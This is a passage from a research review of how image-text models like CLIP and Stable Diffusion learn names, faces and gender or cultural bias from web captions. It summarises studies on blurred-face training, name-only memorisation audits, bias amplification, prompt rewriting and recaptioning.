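The result for the last group is almost the same as CLIP's result for the 500 celebrities. A test of only such people would make the model seem more than five times as good at naming people as it is for the first group. Even the people in the first group were in the public eye at least once. The model would probably do worse at naming Halloway, who has one headshot on three websites, although no one has measured the rate for people like her in a large web dataset.

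### Models trained on blurred faces

The DataComp models could name many people even though they trained on images with blurred faces, as the table of extraction results shows. To find out what the models were using, Webster and Furon edited the test photographs. In one version they kept only the face, and in another they kept everything else but blurred the face heavily. The table gives the share of people named at 95% precision.

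| Model | Normal photograph | Face only | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, trained on visible faces | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14, trained on blurred faces | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16, trained on blurred faces | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.5% |

When shown only the face, the model trained on visible faces still named more than half as many people as it had from normal photographs. ViT-L-14 named almost nobody, so it must have relied heavily on what surrounds the face. The normal photographs are cropped loosely around the head, so they can include hair, a collar and a little background. ViT-L-14 seems to have needed both these details and the face, because it also named almost nobody once the face was heavily blurred. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since the paper's main comparison gives 25% rather than 36% for the same model with normal photographs.

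Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring in DataComp was probably too weak. Another reason could be that the blurring tool missed some faces, as Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool.

Blurring faces leaves the rest of the picture and the name in the caption, so a model can still connect a name with a singer's usual hat, just as it could with the crane behind Halloway. Removing names from the captions would be more direct, but Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt it would be enough, because a model could still connect a face with a film role, an occupation or a username.

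### How much the background matters

Other researchers disagree about how much a model relies on the setting of a photograph. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and three image encoders trained without captions. They compared each photograph with another picture of the same person in a different place, and with a copy of the scene with someone else's face. The encoders responded more to the scene than to the person, but CLIP's vectors still revealed more about identity than those of the other encoders. The researchers work for Persona, an identity-verification company with an interest in tools that match images without recognising faces.

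Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, found that a photograph's background had little effect on whether models could name the person in it. They showed 25,000 photographs of 500 celebrities to five open multimodal assistants, after removing pictures in which the person's name was visible. They then replaced the backgrounds, pixelated the faces, or did both. The table gives the average share of photographs in which the five models correctly named the celebrity when asked.

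| Version of the photograph | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% |
| White background | 6.5% |
| Landscape background | 5.9% |
| Pixelated face | 6.5% |
| Pixelated face, white background | 5.4% |
| Pixelated face, landscape background | 4.8% |

A landscape background lowered the rate by 1.3 percentage points, almost a fifth of the original rate. Caldarella and colleagues are right that the models don't depend on the background, but it helps them more than the small difference suggests.

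The two studies also measured different things. When a program compares two photographs, everything in them affects the similarity, including the wall behind the person. Answering a question about someone's name may use only the small part of the image vector that identifies the person.

The small effect of pixelation in this study is harder to explain, because Webster and Furon's blurring stopped nearly all identification. Caldarella and colleagues covered each face with a 10-by-10 grid, which may have left the skin tone, the hairline and the rough position of the eyes visible. Their photographs also included more of the body. A light blur may therefore protect a person much less than a viewer would expect.

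The developers of three of these assistants had removed people's names from the data they used to connect the image encoder to the language model. Those three still named celebrities about as often as the other two. The models also identified celebrities more easily when their names were more common in LAION-5B. Both findings suggest that the models learned to link names to faces during the earlier training on web data and kept those links through the later training without names.

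Not every recent assistant shows this link. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that the InternVL3.5 models failed to recognise most celebrities, though the 14-billion-parameter version named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in every picture. Commercial assistants such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused most re-identification tasks in *MultiPriv* (2025), but they may still associate names with faces.

### Audits without photographs

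All of these tests require photographs of the person, which regulators may not be allowed to handle and the person may not want to upload. In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) present an audit of CLIP that uses only the person's name. A program searches several times, from different random starting points, for an image input that CLIP would match with the name. If the name was in the training data, the searches should find a better match and agree more closely. The program compares the results with those for random gibberish.

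Cheng and colleagues report better detection than with earlier methods. But gibberish may be too easy a comparison. The words "John" and "Miller" appear many times in CLIP's training data, so "John Miller" could stand out from random letters even if that data did not include the particular John Miller who asked for the audit.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic comparison to test image generators. It collected the names of 1,269 public figures from the English Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure, and paired each with a misspelt version. Jodie Foster became "Jolie Fuster", and Diana Ross became "Dyana Rossi". A generator that has memorised Foster should draw her when given her real name and an invented person when given the misspelt one.

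They had each generator draw four pictures for every name, and a face-recognition model turned each face into a vector *e* of length one. A memorised person should look the same in all four pictures. They measured this with the dispersion δ, the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean $\bar e$:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2=\frac{3}{4}(1-c)$$

The second form follows because the vectors have length one. Here *c* is the average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures. If the four faces have an average similarity of 0.7, δ is 0.225. In the SDXL generator, the misspelt names had an average δ of 0.58, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.23.

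The other measure compares the average face generated for a name with the average faces generated for other names. Someone the generator has memorised should look distinctive, while unfamiliar names should often produce similar, generic people. Unlike the imitation threshold, neither measure requires a count of training images.

Alper and colleagues tested how well the two measures work together by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen real name would look more like a memorised one than a randomly chosen misspelt name would. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

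| Generator | All names | More famous half |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 |

For the least famous tenth of the people, the values fell to between 0.41 and 0.56. This is a good sign, because a generator has probably not memorised these people, so the test should give similar results for their names and invented ones.

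The test is weaker on Flux partly because Flux seems to reproduce fewer people. For example, SDXL drew the actress Casey Wilson recognisably, but Flux drew a stranger. Flux's pictures also tend to vary less, so four similar faces are weaker evidence of memorisation. Alper and colleagues report that some users suspect Flux reproduces fewer people because its training captions were rewritten, as Su and colleagues suspected for artists' names, but nobody has confirmed this.

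The set covers a wider range of fame than earlier ones, but about 74% of the people in it are White and 60% are men. When people rated how closely SDXL's pictures resembled 100 of these public figures, their ratings correlated with the automatic face-recognition score at 0.74 for White figures, but only 0.44 for Black figures and 0.36 for Asian figures. An auditor who relied on the score alone could misjudge more cases among Black and Asian people.

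### Faces for unfamiliar names

Alper and colleagues also examined the people that the image generator SDXL draws for unfamiliar names. They blended several of its pictures into an average face for each of the names "Zayden Chuckson", "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir". The pictures for each name showed different people, but the average face showed what those people had in common, such as apparent gender, race and age.

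People who test a generator by typing in their own name can mistake a chance resemblance for memorisation. If SDXL draws a blonde woman for "Berit Halloway" and Halloway happens to be blonde, she may believe the model has memorised her, although her first name would be enough to produce the resemblance. Comparing several pictures would help, because a memorised face should stay the same, while pictures based only on her name would probably show a different blonde woman each time.

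The three blended faces illustrate these associations but don't show how common or strong the associations are, or which training data they came from.

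## How far caption statistics explain biased output

Captions also tie ordinary words like "engineer" and "nurse" to men or women. If a model learns these associations from its training data, image counts should predict how strongly it links each word with either gender. Girrbach and colleagues tried this with the gender labels they had made for LAION-400M.

### Predicting gender bias by counting

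They took a list of words for people from each of two earlier studies. The longer list covers social roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and the shorter one covers topics such as appearance and healthcare. They kept only words that occur at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 from the longer list and 356 from the shorter one. For each word, they collected the images with that word in the caption, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

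They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate each word *c* with a set of pictures of women, *F*, and a set of pictures of men, *M*:

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar s_F(c)$ and $\bar s_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the pictures of women and of men, and σ(*c*) is the standard deviation of its similarities with all the pictures. A positive value means that the word is more similar to the pictures of women. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.20 with the women and 0.23 with the men, and the standard deviation is 0.04, then *d* is −0.75, which means the word is clearly more similar to the pictures of men.

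The researchers fitted a straight line, with one point per word, to predict the model's bias from the share of women in the data. R² is the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for. For the longer list, R² was 0.71 when the pictures in *F* and *M* came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. The shorter list gave weaker fits, probably because many of its adjectives often describe things other than people.

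For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used prompts like "A picture of a sailor" and aimed for 100 pictures per word that showed exactly one man or woman. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. CompVis had trained both versions on parts of LAION-5B, so the researchers had to assume that words and genders appear together in LAION-5B much as they do in LAION-400M.

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the counts predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This percentage describes how bias differs between words, not the total amount of bias. If a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than its training images showed them, for every word, the line would fit perfectly, with an R² of 1, even though the generator drew far more men than its data contained.

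CLIP tended to associate words more with men even when they appear about equally often with men and women in the data, and Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for many words that appear mostly with women. The researchers think the relationship for Stable Diffusion is S-shaped, so moderate imbalances in the data become extreme ones in the pictures. But fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points.

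Some of the unexplained 30–40% of the variation must be measurement error, so that figure is not an estimate of how much bias the models add. With 100 generated pictures per word, chance alone typically moves a share near 50% by about five points in either direction.

The fit was also poor for the crime words from the researchers' audit. Nearly all of them leaned male in both the captions and CLIP, but the words with the strongest lean in the captions were often not the ones with the strongest lean in CLIP.

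The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions with these words accompany pictures of people who are not white. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight image generators, suggests that rarity in the training data isn't the whole problem. The generators' errors leaned towards stereotypes, whereas if Black people were merely rare in the data, a generator should draw too few of them in every context. *BiasIG* attributes this pattern to stereotypes in the data and to what people choose to report. This is an inference from the generated pictures, so it does not show which captions are responsible.

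### Comparing 131 CLIP models

Differences between models also suggest that training data matters. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. Most of the tests measured whether pleasant words or pictures were closer to one social group than another, for example to women than to men. The choice of training dataset predicted the size of these differences in closeness. Model architecture, model size and the number of training pairs had no significant effect.

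The researchers compared each family of datasets with CC12M, whose creators had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on eight other families had significantly larger effects than models trained on CC12M. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations for one family and 0.31 to 0.40 for the other seven, so those seven differed little from one another.

Ghate and colleagues suggest that removing names may have reduced the bias in CC12M. This is plausible because a first name often indicates gender and sometimes ethnicity. But CC12M also contains different pictures, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the captions.

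### The bias amplification paradox

When a model's output is more skewed than its training data, researchers call this bias amplification. It is puzzling because a model that fits its data well should reproduce the data's proportions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion comes from comparing prompts with the wrong captions. They illustrate this with the word "engineer":

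| Pictures of engineers | Share showing women |
|---|---|
| All training images | 25% |
| Training images whose captions state a gender | 40% |
| Training images whose captions do not | 10% |
| Generated images | 10% |

They define amplification for an occupation as

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. Compared with all training images, amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50|, or 15 percentage points. Compared with the images whose captions do not state a gender, it is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50|, or zero.

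The second comparison is fairer because the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", do not state a gender either. The researchers counted gendered words, pronouns and first names as statements of gender, so "Berit Halloway, structural engineer" would belong in the table's second row if their name-guessing program recognised "Berit" as a woman's name.

The full results are less clear-cut than this example. According to the paper's appendix, women make up 20.6% of the training images for "engineer", but between 0% and 2.6% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. If 10% is the right figure for captions that don't state a gender, seven to ten percentage points of amplification remain. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the simple comparison, citing the drop from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification,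 a reading that Seshadri and colleagues warn against.

### Matching captions to prompts

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts and took 500 images from the training data. CLIP then classified the gender of the person in each image, and its answers matched the majority view of human annotators 98% of the time on a sample of 200.

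| Training images used for the comparison | Average amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Random images with the occupation in the caption | 12.57 points |
| Only those whose captions do not state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Images with the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.35 points |

A word can mean one thing in most training captions and another in a short prompt, so it is better to compare generated images with the captions most similar to the prompt than with every caption containing the word. For example, training captions with "president" include the heads of a business association and a basketball team, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produces national leaders, often American ones. The captions closest to that prompt are also about national leaders.

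Matching the captions removed about two-thirds of the average amplification, but the result depended heavily on the prompt. With the prompt "A photo of the face of", amplification fell from 10.24 points to 1.11, which is not significantly different from zero. With "A portrait photo of", it fell from 17.57 points to 8.72. Perhaps the word "portrait" is itself associated with men, and matching by occupation and general similarity did not remove that association.

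Using the original training captions as prompts reduced average amplification to 0.68 points. The drop is partly automatic, because nearly 60% of the captions state a gender and the generator drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Captions that don't state a gender are a better test, and amplification for those was 2.05 points, although some may still hint at gender through clothing or activities.

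These averages leave out occupations for which the majority gender switched between the training images and the generated ones. Women make up 65% of the training images for "supervisor" but only 5–18% of the generated images. For "surgeon", they make up 30% of the training images but 68–83% of the generated images with three of the four prompts. Low average amplification therefore does not mean the generator reproduced the training data's proportions for every occupation.

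Seshadri and colleagues show that the simple comparison exaggerates how much bias the model adds. This makes no difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets almost only men, but it affects what a developer might try to fix. If the captions are the main problem, rewriting them to resemble real prompts could help.

### Why captions label the unusual case

The researchers found that 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the mechanic's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A writer who expects readers to imagine a man has more reason to add "female" than "male".

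This habit changes the meaning of the word "mechanic" when it stands alone. Women make up 17.6% of the training images for mechanics, so 1,000 such images would divide roughly like this:

| Caption | Women | Men | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a gender | 120 | 247 | 33% |
| Does not | 56 | 577 | 9% |
| All captions | 176 | 824 | 17.6% |

A model trained on these pairs would learn that "mechanic" without a gendered word means a man about nine times out of ten, even though about one in five of the pictures show women. This would happen even if every caption were accurate and well-meant.

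The actual output was less regular. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated almost no women for three of the prompts, but 35% women for "A photo of a mechanic at work". Other words in the prompt can evidently affect the output as much as leaving gender unspecified.

Captions show the reverse pattern for jobs that are done mostly by women. Across the 62 occupations, the share of captions with a female word or name falls as the share of women in the pictures rises (correlation −0.46). People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job, so they are more likely to write "male nurse" than "female nurse", just as they write "female mechanic".

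Linguists call a category "unmarked" when it needs no label. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), people describing pictures in English, Dutch and German mentioned ethnicity mostly when someone was not white. The Dutch and German writers generally described a person as white only to contrast them with someone else in the picture. The participants were paid workers under pressure to find something worth mentioning, so they may have labelled people more often than alt text writers do.

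CLIP shows a similar pattern. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP matches a face better to "a photo of a person" than to a description that also names the person's race. The plain description scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces in three collections, and generally for a smaller share of the Black and Asian faces. This would be expected if captions seldom identify white people as white. But white is at most a weak default, since the figure was only 33% in one collection, and a test of the model cannot confirm that captions caused it.

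### Bias from the text encoder

Some of Stable Diffusion's bias may come from its text encoder, CLIP, rather than from LAION's captions. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the encoder's contribution from the image network's, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data.

The encoded prompts lean male before image generation begins. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with feminine and masculine versions of the same text. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the vectors of the neutral prompts were closer to those of the masculine versions than to those of the feminine ones. Version 1.4 uses OpenAI's encoder and the other two use an openly released one, so the lean doesn't depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's data, though its size might.

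*LightFair* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the encoder matters, because it changed the encoder instead of only measuring it. Reducing the bias in the encoder's vectors made the generated pictures less biased. Its measurements also indicated that the image network increases the bias it receives from the encoder.

### Bias from the sampling process

The way a generator removes noise can change the balance of men and women in its images, even when the training data and the model stay the same. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of noise-removal steps between 6 and 250. With more steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters.

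On Seshadri and colleagues' scale, this is a change of 3.8 points, almost as large as the 4.35 points that remained after they matched captions to prompts. Sampling may not explain those 4.35 points, because the two studies used different versions of the model and one tested only a single occupation. But a setting unrelated to captions could produce a difference of that size.

Roos and colleagues suspect that taking few steps introduces early errors that push some pictures away from the most typical result. Later steps repair the picture but keep the less typical person. The quality score stopped improving while the share of men was still rising, so a developer could use fewer steps and lose little quality.

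Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a prompt, can have a similar influence. In one experiment, a small generator was trained on labeled faces. Most of the faces labeled "young" were women, and most labeled "old" were men. The generated faces were less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed with strong guidance.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let $w_c$ be the share of women that the model would draw for a prompt without extra guidance, and $w_0$ the share it would draw without any prompt. If gender were the only thing that mattered, guidance of strength *g* would produce a share *w* given by

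$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\left(\frac{w_c}{1-w_c}\right)^{g}\left(\frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\right)^{1-g}$$

Suppose $w_0$ is 45.5%, the share of women among the people in LAION-400M with a clear gender label. At a guidance strength of 2, an occupation with 25% women drops to 12%, and one with 60% women rises to 73%. Imbalances grow in both directions, which would help produce the S-shaped curve that Girrbach and colleagues describe.

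The formula overstates the effect in practice. At Stable Diffusion's usual guidance strength of 7.5, it predicts almost no women in the first occupation, but real generators are often less extreme. It also can't explain why some words that appear mostly with images of women produce mostly images of men, because guidance should increase the share of women for those words.

### Bias from added instructions and rewritten prompts

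Many newer image generators use a language model to process the prompt. Developers often give that model a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions for interpreting what the user typed. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues compared four generators that use language models with four that use older text encoders. The generators with language models produced more skewed pictures on average, scoring higher on a scale from 0 (equal shares of every group) to 1.

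The eight generators also differ in their training data and design, so this comparison cannot show that the language models caused the difference. To test the system prompt on its own, the researchers removed it from two generators. They also tried replacing it with instructions to avoid stereotypes, which the language model wrote for each prompt.

| Generator | Usual system prompt | No system prompt | Instructions against stereotypes |
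|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA1.5 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt barely changed the average scores, and SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. The usual instructions are therefore at most a small cause of the bias in these two generators. The new instructions had a larger effect, but both generators remained heavily skewed.

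Park and colleagues also turned the encoded prompts back into text, and found that the gender or other traits in this text matched the pictures 64% of the time. They consider this evidence that bias passes from the text to the image. But if the text and the pictures were each male 70% of the time, they would match 58% of the time by chance, so 64% may be only weak evidence.

Some commercial systems rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, usually without showing the user. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied this in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with and without a country or region. The rewritten prompts for Finland repeatedly mentioned snow, pine and birch, even when the original was about politics or advertising.

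To test whether rewriting prompts affects the pictures, researchers gave both original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that do not rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models drew bindis and curry from the original prompts too.

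This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because only the prompt changed, not the image model. The main experiment covered culture, not gender, in four English-speaking contexts. Even so, the result means that auditors of commercial systems can't assume a stereotype in an image came from the image model's training captions. The language model that rewrote the prompt may have learned the stereotype from different text and added it.

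Another possible cause is the reward models that developers use to improve generators. These models score pictures on attractiveness and how well they fit the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising pictures to score higher on two such models made people of various apparent races look increasingly White.

### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation that Girrbach and colleagues found is most convincing for CLIP models trained from scratch on LAION-400M, because those models' associations with a word can only come from that dataset or from how they were trained on it. Other datasets could have contributed to Stable Diffusion's bias. If photographs of engineers across the web show mostly men, counts from LAION would predict Stable Diffusion's bias even if part of it came from OpenAI's undisclosed data.

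A simple count also misses indirect associations. "Engineer" may lean male in CLIP partly because it often appears in captions with "construction", and "construction" appears with men even in captions that don't mention engineers. Girrbach and colleagues consider accounting for such links a promising way to improve their predictions, but they have not measured them.

The share of women in images captioned with a word such as "engineer" depends on both which pictures are online and how they are captioned. Better captions cannot make up for a shortage of photographs of female engineers, but they could help a great deal if the photographs exist and are captioned "woman at work" or with only a name. The regression does not distinguish between these situations. Doing so would require an experiment that changes the captions but keeps the same pictures.

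## Experiments that rewrite captions

Several research groups have kept a set of pictures and changed the captions. If two models differ only in the captions they trained on, any consistent difference in what they learn comes from the captions. Most of these groups wanted to build better models, so they measured how well a model recognises objects or follows a prompt. They seldom looked at names, gender or race, but their results show how much a model depends on the exact words in its captions.

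### Replacing names with general words

For *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) at Google removed people's names from web captions. They started from about a billion English web pages and kept the 0.2% of image-text pairs that passed their filters. Software then looked up each name in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced it with a general term. It also cut dates, many locations and nationalities, so that "a Pakistani worker" became "a worker".

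In the larger *Conceptual 12M* dataset, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) changed only people's names, replacing them all with the same placeholder to protect privacy. This affected about a quarter of the captions.

The first two rows below come from Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, and the third applies the later rule to the same text.

| Version | Caption |
|---|---|
| Original alt text | "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" |
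| Conceptual Captions | "actor on the red carpet" |
| Conceptual 12M rule | "Former Miss World PERSON on the red carpet" |

A model trained on the second caption cannot learn from it what Priyanka Chopra looks like, or that she once won Miss World. But the caption adds the word "actor", which was not in the original alt text, because the database lists Chopra as one. The picture therefore helps teach the model what actors look like. Many photographs of famous actors come from premieres and award shows, so replacing names with "actor" could lead the model to associate the word more strongly with gowns and red carpets.

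The rewriting also removes artists' names. A caption about two sculptures by Duncan McKellar became one about sculptures "by person", so a model cannot use it to connect the work with the sculptor.

Both datasets exclude captions without an article or a similar word, so Berit Halloway's alt text, "Berit Halloway, structural engineer", would not have been in either.

Sharma and colleagues replaced names mainly because they thought a captioning model could not learn them. They trained one on captions that still had names and showed it a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes on stage in Sydney. The model's caption described Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. It had apparently learned to associate Bieber's name with men singing on stage rather than with a face. This is a single example from an older kind of model, and later CLIP models learned thousands of names.

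Removing a name from a caption can leave other clues to who the person is. One Conceptual 12M caption replaces the name with a placeholder but still describes the person as the first US president to attend a tournament at a certain sumo arena. Most readers could work out who that is, and a model can still connect his face with the words "US president". The names of fictional characters also remained in the dataset, where "pooh" occurs 7,286 times.

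Neither dataset came with a second version that kept the names, so nobody can compare the two versions to measure the effect of replacing the names. The experiment that added as many as 75 captioned photographs per person to Conceptual Captions comes closest to that comparison, because its models learned to match most of those people with their names. However, it added pictures as well as text.

### How recaptioning works

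Recaptioning goes further than replacing names in the web text, because a model writes a new caption for every image. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) describe how they did this at Apple.

The researchers began with a multimodal model that could already discuss pictures. Such models tend to ignore instructions about length and to invent details, so they trained theirs further on a million images with short captions written by people. Another program read any text visible in the pictures, and a language model combined this text with the human captions and rewrote the result in several styles. In a second round, they trained the model on longer descriptions written by human experts.

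The researchers then ran the finished captioner on a dataset of about 300 million web images. It could produce a short caption of 10 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), a longer one of 40 to 60, or a dense one of more than 100. The researchers counted about 2.5 separate statements about the picture in a short caption and about 12 in a dense one.

For Halloway's headshot, a captioner of this kind might write "A smiling woman in a white hard hat stands in front of a yellow crane." This describes the photograph much better than "Berit Halloway, structural engineer" does, but it leaves out her name and occupation. A hard hat is weak evidence that someone is an engineer, and nothing in the picture shows her name.

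Lai and colleagues looked for this kind of loss by counting the distinct entities, such as particular people, places and products, in the captions of 17,500 images. The alt text contained more distinct entities than any of the synthetic captions. The researchers did not report people's names separately.

Recaptioning also replaces one kind of label noise with another. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked 1,000 captions from each of several synthetic datasets for details that the picture did not support.

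| Dataset | Captions without an invented detail | Share of all details that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 29.7% | 24.9% |
| CapsFusion-120M | 72.3% | 14% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 77.9% | 4.2% |

The researchers made Hunyuan-Recap100M themselves at the Chinese company Tencent. Recap-DataComp-1B, a rewritten version of DataComp-1B, has about seven details per caption, and on average nearly two are wrong. CapsFusion's captions are more often free of errors partly because they contain fewer than three details each.

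Mistakes in alt text come from millions of people and programs, and many of them have little in common, but a captioning model can make the same mistake for every similar picture. If it mislabels women in hospitals as nurses, it may do so throughout the dataset, and a model trained on those captions will learn the mistake as if it were true.

### How much web text to keep

According to *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI made recaptioning popular in 2023 with its image generator DALL-E 3. Lai and colleagues note that 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions were synthetic. A generator trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, which is one reason DALL-E 3 expands what the user types.

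The 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* by Esser, Kulal and colleagues, describes training on an even mix of original and synthetic captions. The concern was that a generator trained only on synthetic captions might forget concepts that the captioner does not know, which could include people's names.

The mix of original and synthetic captions could affect whether a model learns to imitate a celebrity. Suppose a celebrity has 1,000 photographs whose original captions all contain the celebrity's name, and the synthetic captions never do. If the training program picks one of the two captions at random each time, the name accompanies about 500 photographs in one pass through the data with an even mix, but only about 50 with DALL-E 3's mix of 95% synthetic captions. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion 1.1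 needed about 400 images to imitate a celebrity. If that figure held for newer models, which nobody has shown, the even mix would provide enough named photographs and DALL-E 3's mix would provide far too few.

This makes recaptioning a plausible reason why some newer generators respond weakly to artists' names, as Su and colleagues suspected. It explains this better for models trained almost entirely on synthetic captions than for those trained on a mix. If the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 kept version 3's even mix of original and synthetic captions, rewriting alone would have halved the number of captions with an artist's name, which should not be enough to make a very common name useless.

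Lai and colleagues tested different caption mixtures on the same images. One of their tests for CLIP resembles identity inference, but with objects. The model has to match a photograph to the right name from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The researchers then removed the text encoder from the test and used linear probing, which meant freezing the image encoder and training a simple classifier on its vectors with labelled examples.

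| Captions used to train CLIP | Objects named correctly | Correct with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| Short synthetic captions | 49.1% | – |
| Longer synthetic captions | 27.3% | 75.7% |
| Longer captions written with the help of alt text | 39.0% | 75.5% |
| Alt text and short synthetic captions | 66.6% | 79.9% |
| Alt text and longer synthetic captions | 66.2% | 80.0% |

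(The paper repeats the mixture's scores for short captions alone, apparently by mistake, which is why one cell is empty.)

When trained only on longer synthetic captions, CLIP named fewer than half as many objects as it did when trained on alt text. The trained classifier did almost equally well with either. The image encoder had evidently learned to tell the objects apart, but the model had not learned which words named them.

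Caption length probably explains part of the drop. The test uses short phrases such as "a photo of" followed by the object, while the longer captions had several dozen tokens, and Lai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch hurt the model's performance. Short synthetic captions caused a smaller drop, which fits this explanation. But that drop was still 16.6 percentage points, and the researchers think the loss of variety and knowledge in the text is another cause.

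Similarly, a CLIP model trained only on synthetic captions might produce distinct vectors for Halloway and Ferrant without connecting either engineer with a name. That would stop someone from finding Halloway by typing her name. It would protect her less from someone who already has a few photographs of her, since that person could compare the vectors or train a classifier. Lai and colleagues did not test faces, so this is an extrapolation from objects.

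CLIP performed best when alt text made up 40–50% of the captions. For image generation, the researchers built their own version of Stable Diffusion 3 and tested it with GenEval, which checks whether generated pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The average score was 62.3 with alt text, 59.1 with longer synthetic captions and 67.4 with both. It was highest when half the captions were synthetic.

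Developers therefore have a reason, unrelated to people, to keep some web text. A company that wanted its model to know dog breeds and car models could keep half the alt text, and actors' names would stay in the data too unless the company removed them separately. GenEval's prompts describe things like two objects side by side and never a particular person, so its result is not evidence of how many names a generator needs.

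### Captioners that read the alt text

A captioner can work from both an image and its existing alt text, correcting the text or adding to it. In *Altogether*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a captioner to do this using alt text that annotators had revised over several rounds to fit the picture. An annotator who has never heard of Halloway could not name her from the photograph alone, but can keep her name if the alt text includes it. Xu and colleagues report that their captions improved both image generation and the naming of objects.

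For *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), Stone, Soltau and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the captions of a billion images. They prompted it to use both the alt text and the web page's title as a guide, to keep specific brand names, and to leave out anything it was unsure of. The new captions averaged 57 words, compared with a median of seven for the alt text.

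In the examples Stone and colleagues give, the rewritten captions kept place names. A caption for a picture of stone columns still named the Pampa shrine in Hampi, and one for a picture of a crowded cricket ground still named Nagpur. The same instructions would probably have kept many people's names too, but the researchers did not measure this.

Zhang and colleagues at Tencent had GPT-4o describe each image, then improve the description using the image's title. Their rule was stricter: GPT-4o could add the name of a person or place only if it could infer the name from the picture. After people corrected the results, the team trained a smaller model to write captions in the same way, then trained it further to prefer captions without invented details.

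The difference matters for someone like Halloway. These invented captions show what each approach might produce:

| What the captioner works from | Possible caption |
|---|---|
| The photograph | "A smiling woman in a white hard hat stands in front of a yellow crane." |
| The photograph, alt text and page title | "Berit Halloway, a structural engineer at Corran Bridges, smiles in front of a yellow crane." |
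| The photograph and alt text, with names only if the picture supports them | "A structural engineer in a white hard hat smiles in front of a yellow crane." |

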